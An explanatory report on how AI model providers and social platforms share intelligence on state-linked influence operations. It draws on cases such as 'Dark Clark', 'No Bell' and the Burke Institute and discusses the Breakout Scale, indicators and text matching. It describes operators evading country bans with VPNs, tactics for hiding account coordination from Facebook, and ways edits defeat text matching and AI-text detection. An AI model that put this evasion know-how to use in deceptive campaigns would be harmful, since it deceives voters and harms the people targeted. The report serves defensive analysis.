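# Sharing intelligence on state-linked misuse between AI model providers and social platforms

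## What does state-linked abuse look like, and what can each company see of it?

An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Governments ran them through forged letters, front organizations and friendly newspapers long before the internet. Much of this work has since moved to social media, and in the past few years the people who do it have also started using AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to plan, write and translate. Model providers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, run the models and can examine what users type into them. Platforms, such as Facebook, X, TikTok, YouTube and Telegram, host what the public reads. One company may hold the draft of a fake story while another holds the account that published it, and usually neither can tell from its own records that the two are connected. Sharing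 information would help, but it also creates problems.

### What counts as an influence operation

Definitions of influence operations differ slightly. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines them as deceptive attempts to shape opinion or politics "without revealing the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them". An academic paper, *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, also includes partly covert efforts, which is useful because an effective front organization does much of its work openly.

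Either way, the test is whether the people behind a post are hiding who they are. The content is a poor guide, because an influence operation can spread messages that are true, moderate and widely held, and a false and inflammatory post can be ordinary political speech if the poster is who they appear to be. One China-origin group in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* produced comments and images attacking US tariffs, a position many Americans sincerely hold. The group told the model to leave China's leader Xi Jinping out of the output and include only President Trump, but that instruction was not visible in the finished images.

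Fraud uses many of the same tricks, especially fake personas, but the fraudster wants the victim's money. The scammers in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) had ChatGPT write messages that might engage their targets better and sound less foreign. Hacking means breaking into computers or accounts, and OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) covers it in a separate chapter. Some operations combine hacking and influence. In 2016 Russia's military intelligence service stole thousands of emails from the Democratic National Committee, then invented a "hacktivist" to offer them to journalists. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) traces that operation from theft to publication.

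An operation is state-linked if a government runs it, or if a contractor or proxy runs it and evidence ties that group to a government. The strength of that evidence varies widely from case to case.

### "Dark Clark" from start to finish

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, covers two campaigns, one from Russia and one from Iran. OpenAI named the Russian campaign "Dark Clark" after a fake persona, Mia Clark. It targeted Latin America, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation there and partly to interfere in the politics of countries such as Argentina and Bolivia.

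An operation first needs an internet connection that hides its origin, email addresses, accounts and a way to pay. OpenAI does not allow access to its models from Russia, so the operators used VPNs, services that route traffic through another location, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). Payment also leaves traces. All Eyes On Wagner's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) reproduces invoices from another case, for two basic subscriptions at a little over €20 a month each. The investigators traced them to a Russian influence coordinator in the Central African Republic. The billing address was a Madrid building with tourist apartments. One invoice carried the name of a man who had worked at the French embassy in the Central African capital and whom media tied to the same network had smeared. Nobody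 has shown that these accounts were connected to Dark Clark.

Once they had access, Dark Clark's operators used ChatGPT to translate and edit, and to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the fakes circulated. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a recording that the group released during protests in Bolivia in May. In it, a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government denied this. In another fake, Ukraine's consul in Ecuador appeared to insult Ecuadorians.

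In the hoax that spread furthest, the operators said they emailed schools in Lima from an address that imitated the regional education authority's. The emails told the schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader of the Second World War era whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) cites a Peruvian news report that one such event took place. A Polish outlet then ran the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera.

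Alongside the hoaxes, the operators ran a front called the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and the region's relations with India. Posing as Mia Clark, they hired local researchers, paid their salaries and directed their work. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation* (Lautman, 2026) reports that the center published more than 60 articles, many of them original research. The researchers apparently did not know they were working for Russians. OpenAI concluded that the operators controlled the center, rather than just monitoring it or working for it, because their chats covered wage scales and hiring and firing decisions.

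The operators mostly used OpenAI's models to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them using the models for campaign content, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). This affects what a provider could pass on, because such reports describe who did what in the operators' own words.

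Such a report is probably quite reliable about methods but much less reliable about results. KPBS (2025), a US public broadcaster, reported that in an operation OpenAI disclosed in June 2025, the operators had ChatGPT write a performance review of their work, and that their conduct on social media closely matched the procedures in it. Dark Clark's operators, however, exaggerated their successes and took credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI therefore checked their claims against public evidence. The Peruvian story holds up better than most because the press articles and the politician's response exist independently of anything the operators wrote.

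### How strong is the link to the Russian state?

The operators wrote to ChatGPT mainly in Russian and appeared to be in Russia. That is decent evidence of the country involved, but a private firm could leave the same traces, and OpenAI named no government agency. It did point to possible ties with Politology, an organization that grew out of the influence business of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, founder of the Wagner mercenary group. Johnson notes that the operators asked ChatGPT about Politology far more than about any other Russian organization. Lautman adds that they claimed credit for activities others had already linked to Politology, including spreading an invented story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought expensive Cartier collars for his dogs.

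The overlap could mean that Dark Clark was part of Politology. But Dark Clark's staff also took credit for other people's work, so they may have been padding their reports with a better-known group's achievements. OpenAI could not determine which explanation was right.

The next link, from Politology to the government, is better supported. IStories' *The Central African Republic Supports Trump* (2026) draws on leaked internal documents that repeatedly mention help from the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. All Eyes On Wagner goes further and says the SVR directly controls Politology's operations and finances. Dark Clark can therefore be attributed to Russian actors with some confidence and to Politology with much less, and its link to the state depends mainly on its link to Politology. A warning to a platform that said only "Russian state operation" would omit these distinctions.

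### Who sees which part

OpenAI argued in 2024 that AI companies sit in the middle of the chain of services that operators use. The operators it had caught usually came to its models after acquiring internet access, email addresses and social media accounts, but before releasing finished posts or malware. This places email and internet providers "upstream" of the model provider and social media platforms "downstream". A company in the middle can sometimes connect cases that look unrelated to companies at either end. In August 2024, for instance, a Microsoft report on Iranian websites led OpenAI to related ChatGPT accounts, and after OpenAI shared what it found, Meta tied an Instagram account to a 2021 Iranian campaign aimed at Scotland.

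Dark Clark fits this picture only partly. Its heaviest use of ChatGPT came at the end of the chain, after the fakes were published. A report at that stage is too late to stop the hoax, but it may still expose the accounts and addresses behind the next one.

| Stage | What the model provider sees | What the platform sees | What neither sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Getting access | Sign-up email, login data (often a VPN address), payment details | The same kinds of data for its own accounts | The operators' real location, if they hide it well; who funds them |
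| Preparing | Prompts, drafts, translations | Nothing yet | Work done by hand, or with a model that runs on the operators' own computers |
| Posting | Usually nothing, unless operators paste posts or replies back into the chat | Accounts, posts, networks of accounts that act together, audience | Private email and phone calls |
| Press pickup | Drafts of pitches to editors; published articles, like anyone else | Links to the articles and who shares them | What editors, schools or hired staff reply, and whether they suspect anything |
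| Reporting to superiors | Internal reports, if a model helps write them | Nothing | The superior's identity; reports written without a model |

Any single provider sees less of an operation than the provider's column suggests, because operators spread their work across several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for use in other companies' models.

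A company can also hold evidence of abuse without noticing it. The accounts that OpenAI traced from the invoices had mainly translated and summarized press reviews about the Central African Republic and done open-source research. A journalist, a charity or a student might ask for the same things. All Eyes On Wagner points out that no single request of this sort would set off a safeguard. It took two invoices from outside the company to connect the accounts to a Russian network.

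Platforms, by contrast, can see accounts posting in coordination and count the audience, but they can't see why the accounts are posting. In the Peruvian case, they had little to observe until the story had reached the press.

### Measuring how far an operation gets

Investigators usually rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo proposed in 2020. Nimmo argued that outsiders can almost never measure whether an operation is changing minds while it is running, and often cannot tell what it was for. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm, organized two opposing rallies in Houston. Under a dozen protesters turned up against an estimated 60 counter-protesters, and nobody was hurt. Whether that was a success depends on what the operators wanted, which outsiders don't know. Outsiders can see how a message spreads, so the scale is based on where an operation planted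 its message and whether people outside that first community then carried it further, which Nimmo calls a breakout.

| Category | What it takes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | One platform, no breakout | A 2017 Polish campaign on Twitter: 15,000 tweets in minutes, none within a couple of hours |
| 2 | Breakout on one platform, or several platforms without breakout | Spamouflage Dragon, a pro-China network whose accounts drew reactions only from one another |
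| 3 | Breakouts on several platforms | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory, before the press covered it |
| 4 | Mainstream media carry the story | Endless Mayfly, an Iranian operation whose fake Qatar story Reuters briefly reported |
| 5 | A politician, celebrity or other prominent figure amplifies it | Dark Clark |
| 6 | A policy response, other concrete action, or a call for violence | The 2016 Democratic email leak, after which the party's chair resigned |

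An operation's rating can rise and fall over time. Most of the operations OpenAI has caught rated low. It placed all four networks with election content that it disrupted in roughly the first nine months of 2024 in Category 2. Dark Clark was the first operation it placed in Category 5. It rated the Iranian campaign it exposed on the same day Category 4 for nearly 100 articles under seven fake bylines, and Category 2 for its social media comments.

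The rating of 5 appears to be based on one politician's response to one story, and it doesn't measure how many Peruvians or Poles changed their views. One could even argue for a 6, since at least one school seems to have held an event because of a forged email. *Towards A New Toolkit* objects that the scale suits operations that try to go viral but has limits for others. The Social Research Center may be one of those others, as it is hard to see what its articles about India and Latin America would have gained from going viral.

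Bot Mutiny reports that, among the 30 covert operations OpenAI has exposed in two and a half years, those that placed material in real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. This is a problem for any scheme that connects only model providers and platforms, because the operations that reach furthest do so partly through editors, schools and hired staff, whose activity neither kind of company can see clearly.

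### Five tests for sharing

Any arrangement for passing warnings between providers and platforms has to cope with five things, and Dark Clark touches on all of them.

Signal quality depends on how accurate, timely and new to the recipient a warning is, and whether it is detailed enough to act on. A warning that repeats an operator's boast as fact is inaccurate. False positives are warnings about people or accounts that have done nothing wrong. The center's researchers, for example, worked for the operation every day, apparently in good faith, and if one of them posted a link to their own article, the account could look like part of the network. Free riding means using what others share while contributing little or nothing, which is tempting when investigations cost money and a rival's warning is free.

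Privacy is a more serious problem for model providers than for platforms, because chats are private and much of what platforms act on is already public. Dark Clark's chats, for example, covered the pay, hiring and firing of people who did not know they were involved. Sharing also raises the question of who is legally liable if a platform closes a genuine researcher's account because of a provider's warning, or if the provider broke the law by sharing the information.

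## What do AI labs and platforms already tell each other?

Companies already share some of this evidence voluntarily. They publish threat reports and send one another private tips, and since March 2025 several leading AI developers have shared information under an agreement organized by the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body. The tips are harder to check than the public reports, because often the only trace of one is a line at the end of a case study where the company says it shared information with "industry partners". In a few cases, though, the companies have said who told whom and what happened next.

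### Public threat reports

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all publish case studies of operations they have disrupted, but the case studies vary in how useful they are to other companies. The most useful items are indicators, which are specific details an investigator can search for, such as web domains or account names.

| Company | Main threat reports since January 2025 | Indicators | How it describes reach |
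| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | February, June and October 2025; February, June and August 2026, and October 8, 2026 (the "Dark Clark" report) | A few domains, hashtags and account names, mostly in the text and screenshots | Breakout Scale |
| Anthropic | March, August and November 2025; September 2026 | Lists of domains, X accounts and server addresses | Breakout Scale |
| Meta | February, May and December 2025; March and August 2026 | Files on GitHub, a public site for sharing code | Followers and advertising spending |

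OpenAI's reports explain who the operators seemed to be, what they asked the model for and where the results appeared, but neither the February nor the June 2026 report has a list of indicators attached. OpenAI apparently passes such details on privately. It said in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) that it had shared "detailed threat indicators with industry peers", but did not name the peers.

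Anthropic publishes less often but gives readers more to search for. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes about 70 invented local news sites, each paired with an X account, and more than 250 fake accounts that commented on the articles. Anthropic printed a sample of the domains and X accounts, along with a technical identifier that tied the network to one account, and offered the full list separately. An investigator at X could start from these details, but the public list came out a year after the sites showed signs of coordination on September 11, 2025, when they published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Anthropic may have warned X much sooner, but it doesn't mention a warning in its account of the case.

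Meta still publishes its reports, but less often. Its list of them (Meta, 2026) shows monthly reports for most of 2020 and 2021 and quarterly ones from 2022 until May 2025. In August 2025 Meta announced a change of format (Meta, 2025), and the next report did not appear until December. Meta now calls the series semiannual. Influence operations fill one of five chapters; the others cover fraud, terrorism, commercial spyware and the misuse of Meta's own AI.

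A half-yearly report often comes too late for an election. The August edition of Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a network that promoted a party and a Russian-Armenian billionaire in Armenia's parliamentary election in June. Meta attributed it to ANO Dialog, an organization that the Moscow city government founded. The network was also active on TikTok and YouTube. Unless those companies found it themselves or heard about it privately, they learned of it from Meta's report about two months after the vote.

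Google and Microsoft publish on influence operations mainly through the teams that also track hackers. Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns, reported on the Chinese fake accounts that attacked rare-earth mining companies in 2022. Microsoft's public reports have also served as tips to other companies. Its August 2024 report on a group it calls Storm-2035 led first OpenAI and then Meta to Iranian accounts.

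Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, argues in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* (2026) that AI labs should report as routinely as social media companies have learned to. Brandt says regular reports would give journalists and researchers leads and let other companies act. The argument is reasonable, but Meta has moved from monthly reports to two a year, so labs that copied current platform practice would still leave long gaps between reports.

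### Private tips

In the best-documented tip of the past year, Meta shared its findings on a Russian-origin network with OpenAI, which ran its own investigation and removed the network from its services, according to the March edition of Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026). Meta had found 37 Facebook accounts and 29 Pages that posed as grassroots news sources in Angola, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa, with some AI-generated branding.

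OpenAI confirmed in February 2026 that the case had started with a lead from Meta. It banned one ChatGPT account and named the operation "No Bell", after an article proposing Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize. The chats contained things that Facebook could not have seen, including the user's statement that the point was to antagonize Donald Trump's team, and instructions and edits in Russian that the user attributed to a manager. OpenAI also found that the account had written long articles for African news websites, many under the byline "Dr Manuel Godsin". It found no credible evidence that Godsin exists, despite 53 articles online. OpenAI saw little impact on social media but rated the operation at the low end of Category 4 because of the long articles. The tip therefore led from Facebook Pages to the more effective part of the operation.

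In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave Meta a tip. OpenAI had banned Russian accounts that used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel whose "sovereignty index" flattered Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some with the wrong author's name. After reviewing OpenAI's information, Meta removed 7 Facebook accounts, 9 Pages and 8 Instagram accounts. Meta also found about $6,400 of advertising, paid for partly in Guatemalan quetzales, and videos of nonexistent people talking to the camera. OpenAI did not report finding either.

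Here a lab's finding clearly led a platform to remove accounts, but the one documented removal covers a small part of the operation's audience. About 200 accounts followed the Facebook Pages and about 200 followed the Instagram accounts. According to OpenAI, the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. The operation also posted on X, LinkedIn and Substack. Neither company reported what happened on Telegram or these other platforms.

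The Burke case also shows why the recipient needs to check shared intelligence before acting on it. *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the institute rejected the accusation. The institute argued that other people's use of its publications did not prove cooperation or a common purpose. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a George Washington University professor whom the site listed as an expert, said she had no association with it. A platform that treated every name on the site as part of the network would have included her. OpenAI could not determine how a handful of real people in Israel, who may have represented the institute at conferences, were related to the operators in Russia.

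Other cases are less clear. In May 2024 OpenAI and Meta both acted against STOIC, an Israeli company whose staff had used OpenAI's models to write articles and comments for Instagram, Facebook, X and their own websites. One company may have tipped off the other, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't confirm it. The announcement covered four other cases as well and included only a general statement about sharing indicators.

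Meta's March report similarly doesn't name the company that shared information with it. After reviewing information from an "industry peer", Meta removed a network that it attributed to the Pakistani military's public relations wing. The network's Facebook Pages had about 64,000 followers. The operators had used AI to pick targets, write posts and create video journalists, so the peer could have been an AI lab. They also posted on X and YouTube, so it could just as well have been another platform.

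Anthropic's statements are even vaguer. After an operation that produced fake news for rural Bangladesh, Anthropic said it had shared indicators with "the relevant distribution platforms and other partners". It made similar statements in cases involving Russian state media staff and three Iranian propaganda institutions. It did not report what resulted from the sharing in any of these cases.

In the better-documented cases, the recipient investigated for itself before removing anything. Meta describes the information it exchanges as investigative leads that help each company look for violations on its own service. This takes time, but a wrongly suspected account may be cleared because the recipient does not act on the sender's suspicion alone.

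### Two Chinese operations

OpenAI doesn't mention a tip in its accounts of two of its most revealing cases, both involving operators likely in China. The cases show what a lab might have been able to pass on, and when.

In mid-October 2025 a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticized human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia and soon became prime minister. The six-part plan included negative comments, complaints sent to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts posing as foreign residents, and efforts to stir up anger about US tariffs. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a status report, which made clear that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. OpenAI searched for a hashtag from the report that translates as "right-wing symbiont" and found it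 on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv. OpenAI's models had apparently not produced the posts.

The user called this kind of work "cyber special operations" and described an operation with at least hundreds of staff and more than 100 tactics. According to one monthly report, teams in the user's province had tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models that anyone can download and run on their own computers. OpenAI could not confirm this. If it is true, no model provider could have seen that part of the work, and switching models was very easy for the operators.

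So the refused request may have been the only early warning available to any company. In those two weeks, OpenAI could have told X the target and the planned themes, but probably not the accounts, since many of the ones it later found were created in late October. OpenAI did not say when its investigators noticed the user or whether they warned anyone. A warning might have made little difference, because by the user's own count platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, and most of the posts OpenAI found had no engagement.

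According to the same user, the operators claimed to have filed thousands of false complaints to get a dissident's X account restricted. The user also said that a Chinese official had described how operators forged documents from a US county court and presented them to a platform to trigger a takedown, though they did not complete the attempt. Platforms therefore have good reason to verify both the sender and the contents of any outside warning.

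The other case, "Data Center Bandwagon", is in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). The operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. They prompted ChatGPT in Chinese for English comments and images arguing that AI data centers were raising ordinary families' electricity bills. They once asked for comic strips about a power grid operator's auction prices, based on a real article in a regional newspaper. Accounts that were probably fake then posted the material on X, with links to genuine news stories. Few people engaged with it.

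Platforms would probably be more interested in the operators' other uses of ChatGPT than in the posts. The operators had it edit their work reports, and one about Facebook covered how to build believable everyday personas, combine unpaid posts with advertising, keep backup accounts and separate the accounts' activity so that Facebook would not notice the coordination. They also asked for code to automate logins across several platforms. Meta's investigators would presumably want to read the Facebook report. OpenAI summarized it publicly but did not mention sending it to Meta or warning X. Some accounts connected with "Tech and Tariffs", the other campaign in OpenAI's report, disappeared from X, apparently because X had suspended them independently.

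OpenAI also has a possible conflict of interest, because it depends on data centers and the campaign criticized them. Many Americans sincerely worry about electricity prices, and OpenAI acknowledged that the debate was legitimate. It bases its case on the Chinese prompts, the VPNs and the work reports, which are decent evidence about the operators. A platform that receives such a warning would still do well to ignore the opinions expressed and check whether the accounts were fake.

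### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing AI developers have to a standing channel for sharing information. In March 2025 its members were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, and all of them signed an information-sharing agreement. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (2025) describes it as voluntary, with legal protections, and restricted to member firms. Meta is the only member whose main business is social platforms, but Google owns YouTube and Microsoft owns LinkedIn, so on paper the Forum already includes some platform owners as well as model providers.

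The agreement covers three categories of information, and influence operations fit badly into all of them.

| Category | What it covers | Would an influence operation fit? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around the safeguards) | Only the trick would fit, if the operators used one |
| Threats | Unauthorized access to models, or manipulation of them; examples include threat actors and cyber-threat indicators | Arguably, where operators use a VPN to get around a ban on their country |
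| Capabilities of concern | Model abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with weapons or hacking, or acting autonomously | Probably not; persuasion is not among the examples |

The "threats" category is the most likely to cover state-linked misuse. An operator who uses a VPN to get around OpenAI's country bans has arguably gained unauthorized access, and the Forum's examples include information about "potential threat actors". But the category concerns threats to the models, while a platform needs to know about threats to its users, such as fake accounts and websites. The Forum also limits the agreement to matters "unique to frontier AI", which a list of fake Facebook Pages is not. It calls the scope narrow and lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and advanced cyber threats as examples. Because it introduces these examples with the word "including",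 a state-linked operation could also qualify as a national security matter, but only on a generous reading.

The Forum has addressed this subject in one way. It said it had helped notify researchers at other firms about OpenAI's threat intelligence reports, many of which cover influence operations. That is useful, though the reports were going to be published anyway.

It is also uncertain what a recipient may do with the information, because the Forum's announcement has no list of permitted uses. This matters little for most members but could be decisive for Meta. If OpenAI sent a warning to Meta's AI safety staff through the Forum, the published description leaves unclear whether they could pass it to the investigators who remove Facebook accounts. A company's lawyers would want to know before the first warning arrived.

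The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had shared information in the first year, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They also used the channel to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve either legitimate or dangerous purposes. The Forum gave no figures for how much members shared. It plans to try sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier AI developers, so social platforms that don't build frontier models would not be in the first group. The Forum also hopes to open other channels among industry, governments and others. Its *FMF Information Sharing* page, which lists an issue brief from May 2026, still gives the same three categories.

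In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google shared information about attempts to copy their models. The usual method is distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one, often by sending it huge numbers of questions. Anthropic now treats illicit distillation as a category of misuse alongside hacking and influence operations. Labs have a commercial reason to share information about copying, because a copier blocked by one lab can go to the next, and each lab stands to lose business. An influence operation mostly harms other people, such as voters, dissidents, or the academics whose names it borrows. That difference probably explains some of the gap between sharing on copying and sharing on influence operations, but the copying case suggests that competition alone does not prevent labs from warning each other.

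### What is missing

No company publishes how many tips it sends or receives in a year, how many lead to a removal, how long that takes or how many turn out to be wrong. Meta's count of the accounts it removed after OpenAI's tip about the Burke Institute is among the best outcome data available. Companies also choose which cases to write up, and are probably less likely to include tips that led nowhere. The successes above therefore show that sharing can work, but not how often it does.

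The companies also have no common format. OpenAI scatters its indicators through the text of its reports, Anthropic prints them in lists, and Meta uploads them as files. They use different names too. The African operation that OpenAI calls "No Bell" appears in Meta's March report only as the first Russian case. A reader can match the two from the countries, the dates and the companies' references to each other, but a computer would have difficulty matching them from lists of indicators. The companies also measure operations differently. OpenAI and Anthropic rate them on the Breakout Scale, while Meta counts followers and advertising spending.

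Small platforms have no obvious way to take part in this sharing. The "cyber special operations" user claimed that the work ran across more than 300 foreign platforms, and OpenAI found likely traces on Tumblr and the design site Behance as well as the larger services. The Burke Institute's operators placed invented papers on academic hosting sites. Such a site can download Meta's files from GitHub if someone there knows about them and has time to search. The Forum's agreement does not include such sites, and the documented private tips were between very large companies. For terrorism, by contrast, Meta describes how the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism maintains shared technical tools for companies of all sizes. For influence operations, Meta describes only leads between companies, public indicator files and an archive for vetted researchers.

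Labs also need information back from platforms. OpenAI investigated accounts linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network with a large Telegram channel, and found that one user had generated seven tweets from a single prompt. Six of them appeared on six different X accounts. One drew more than 150,000 views and another drew 57. OpenAI could not establish how the text got from ChatGPT to those accounts. X could check whether the accounts shared devices or logins, which would help show whether they were a fake network or a group of sympathetic people receiving scripts. Even a follower count would help a lab judge an operation's reach. OpenAI concluded that "No Bell" had achieved little on social media, citing one Facebook Page with some 3,000 followers and three with almost none. Meta, which could see all 29 Pages, counted about 30,000 followers.

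## Which signals could a platform act on, and how would they be passed?

A platform can act quickly on a warning only if the warning contains something to look up. Web domains are ideal because platforms already scan the links that people post. A finding such as "these are probably contractors for a provincial government" may matter more, but it gives the platform nothing to search for. The details that are easiest to look up also tend to be the ones an operator can replace quickly.

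The table starts with the most specific signals. The lifetimes are rough estimates, and careless operators keep using the same details for much longer.

| Signal | How a platform would match it | Rough shelf life | Effort to change | Innocent people it could expose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domain or link | Search posts, ads and profiles | Months, sometimes over a year | Low | Readers who shared the link; owners of hacked sites |
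| Email address | Compare with sign-up and recovery addresses | Months | Low | Few, unless the operator stole it |
| Phone number | Same | Weeks to months | Low to moderate | Whoever gets the number next |
| Payment details | Compare with advertising accounts | Months | Moderate | Anyone whose name or card the operator borrowed |
| Internet address | Compare with login records | Hours to days | Very low | Everyone using the same VPN server |
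| Exact text | Search for the wording | Days | Very low | People who copied or quoted it |
| Image fingerprint | Compare with fingerprints of uploads | Weeks | Low | People who shared the same picture |
| Persona name or account handle | Look up the account | Until the account closes | Low | The operation's targets; people with the same name |
| Working pattern | Compare posting times and account creation dates | Months | Moderate | People with similar hours or interests |
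| Written account of tactics | Investigators read it and write new detection rules | A year or more | High | Few, if the sender removes names |

### Domains, contact details and internet addresses

The Burke Institute's website was about 18 months old when OpenAI exposed it, so a warning would have been worth sending at almost any point before then. Operations sometimes keep using a brand even after it is exposed. OpenAI first reported on "Stop News", an operation apparently run by a Russian marketing company, in October 2024. A year later, OpenAI found the operators still writing for websites that posed as the same news outlets in Africa and Britain.

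A list of domains linked to an operation can include sites that belong to other people. OpenAI at first thought Stop News had "information partnerships" with British websites. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, and open-source researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add material to the sites without the administrators' knowledge. A platform that blocked every domain carrying Stop News articles would have blocked these victims' sites too. A raw export of the links that the "Data Center Bandwagon" accounts posted would also have included real newspapers.

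Email addresses work well for matching records between two companies because almost every service asks for one and people reuse them. In a Chinese hacking case, OpenAI said the address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. An operator can avoid such a match at almost no cost by creating a new address for each service. Phone numbers cost a little more to replace, but US carriers can give a disconnected number to a new customer after 45 days, so a match on an old number may point to the wrong person.

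Payment details are harder to fake, and platforms hold them for anyone who buys ads. But companies often store a card as a token from their payment processor, and two companies' tokens for the same card may not match. The billing name is easier to compare but less reliable, because operators can use someone else's, as they seem to have done on one of the Central African invoices.

IP addresses are the weakest of these signals, because operators often connect through VPNs and thousands of customers can share one VPN server. Two logins from the same address are worth investigating if they occur within a minute of each other, but are almost useless as evidence if they are a month apart.

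### Handles, images and habits

Operators paste a lot of account names into chatbots, but someone has to read the chats before those names are passed to a platform. OpenAI describes how the Data Center Bandwagon group used ChatGPT to extract usernames, put X or YouTube links in front of them and format them for spreadsheets. Some of those handles may have belonged to the group, and others to people it planned to harass. The same group asked for insults aimed at the X account run by the team of Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li". A script that forwarded every handle in the chats to X would have reported Li's team along with the people attacking it.

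For images, platforms use a perceptual fingerprint, a short code that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses the picture. Meta's PDQ turns an image into 256 bits, and its developers suggest treating two images as a match if they differ in 31 bits or fewer. Cropping or a large caption can push an image past that limit. The Data Center Bandwagon operators added text to generic pictures of the electricity market, so a looser limit might also flag people who had posted the original pictures.

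Even a true match doesn't prove that two accounts have the same owner. An X account from the "Tech and Tariffs" campaign posted images of the Philippine president that accounts from an earlier Chinese operation had also shared. OpenAI judged that this wasn't enough to link the two operations conclusively.

Working patterns are more useful for grouping accounts than for identifying the people behind them. In a Korean-language hacking case, OpenAI saw many accounts that were each devoted to one task and active in narrow time windows that fitted the UTC+8 and UTC+9 time zones. North Korea uses UTC+9, but so do South Korea and Japan, and China uses UTC+8. OpenAI considered the evidence consistent with North Korean hackers but did not attribute the activity to them.

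Grouping can still find accounts that a text search would miss. Some fake X accounts claimed that their ChatGPT data had leaked, and none appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models. OpenAI linked them to Tech and Tariffs partly because accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. It then checked everyone else who had quoted that post, and all the accounts looked fake, with late-2025 creation dates and few or no followers.

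A written account of tactics stays useful longest, since an operator can buy a new domain more easily than retrain a team, but publicity shortens that time. After months of online discussion about em dashes as a sign of AI writing, a scam network asked ChatGPT to leave them out. Stop News cut back sharply on AI images, and OpenAI notes that VIGINUM dated the drop to when Meta and OpenAI published their reports. A private warning about tactics may therefore stay useful longer than a published one.

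### Why edited text is hard to match

Suppose a lab knows that an operator generated a certain 30-word comment and wants X to find it. If the operator pasted it unchanged, X can search for the exact wording. Changing one word defeats that search, so engineers usually compare short runs of words instead. A 30-word comment contains 26 runs of five words. Changing a word in the middle alters five of them and leaves 21 intact, which is still a strong match. Changing every fifth word, six in all, alters all 26.

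Operators also change text without trying to evade detection. Stop News had ChatGPT write a video script in Russian and translate it into French. The caption on the TikTok video contained a grammatical error that was not in the translation, which suggested to OpenAI that the caption was transcribed from the audio. Sometimes there is no model text to find, as with the articles that Dark Clark's hired researchers apparently wrote themselves.

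A platform could try to detect AI writing in general. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, argue that AI-generated text has no consistent definition, because people edit what models write and models influence how people write. They recommend treating a detector's result as a reference, never as decisive. Researchers are still looking for signs that survive editing. *Robust LLM-Generated Text Detection through Matched Conditional-Response Probing* (2026) describes a method based on the idea that AI text often expands a short instruction. A model writes a short description of the text, then measures how much easier the text is to predict with the description than without it. The researchers expect this difference to separate human from machine writing even after rewriting. But many honest people post AI-written text, so even a perfect detector would give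 a platform little reason to remove anything.

A more direct approach is a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that the provider builds into the text. In the "greenlist" method, before choosing each token (a word or piece of a word), the model uses a secret key to mark part of its vocabulary, say a quarter, as green, then slightly favors green tokens. Anyone with the key can count the green tokens, which should make up about a quarter of ordinary text and noticeably more of watermarked text.

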